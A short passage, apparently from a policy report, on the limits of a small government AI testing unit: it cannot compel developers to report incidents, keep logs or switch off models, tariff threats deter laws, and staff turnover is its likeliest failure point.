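It would also have no power to make a company report an incident, keep its logs or switch off a model. A government could pass a law requiring these things, but Dias notes that the EU's AI Act has already brought threats of tariffs. Few developing countries could withstand tariffs, especially if they depend on foreign aid. A reporting clause in an agreement with a developer is a less risky substitute, but it works only as long as the company honours it.

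Staff turnover is the most likely cause of failure. If both engineers leave, testing stops until the government can replace them. The unit can limit the damage by writing down how it runs each test and training one or two of the CSIRT's staff to repeat it.
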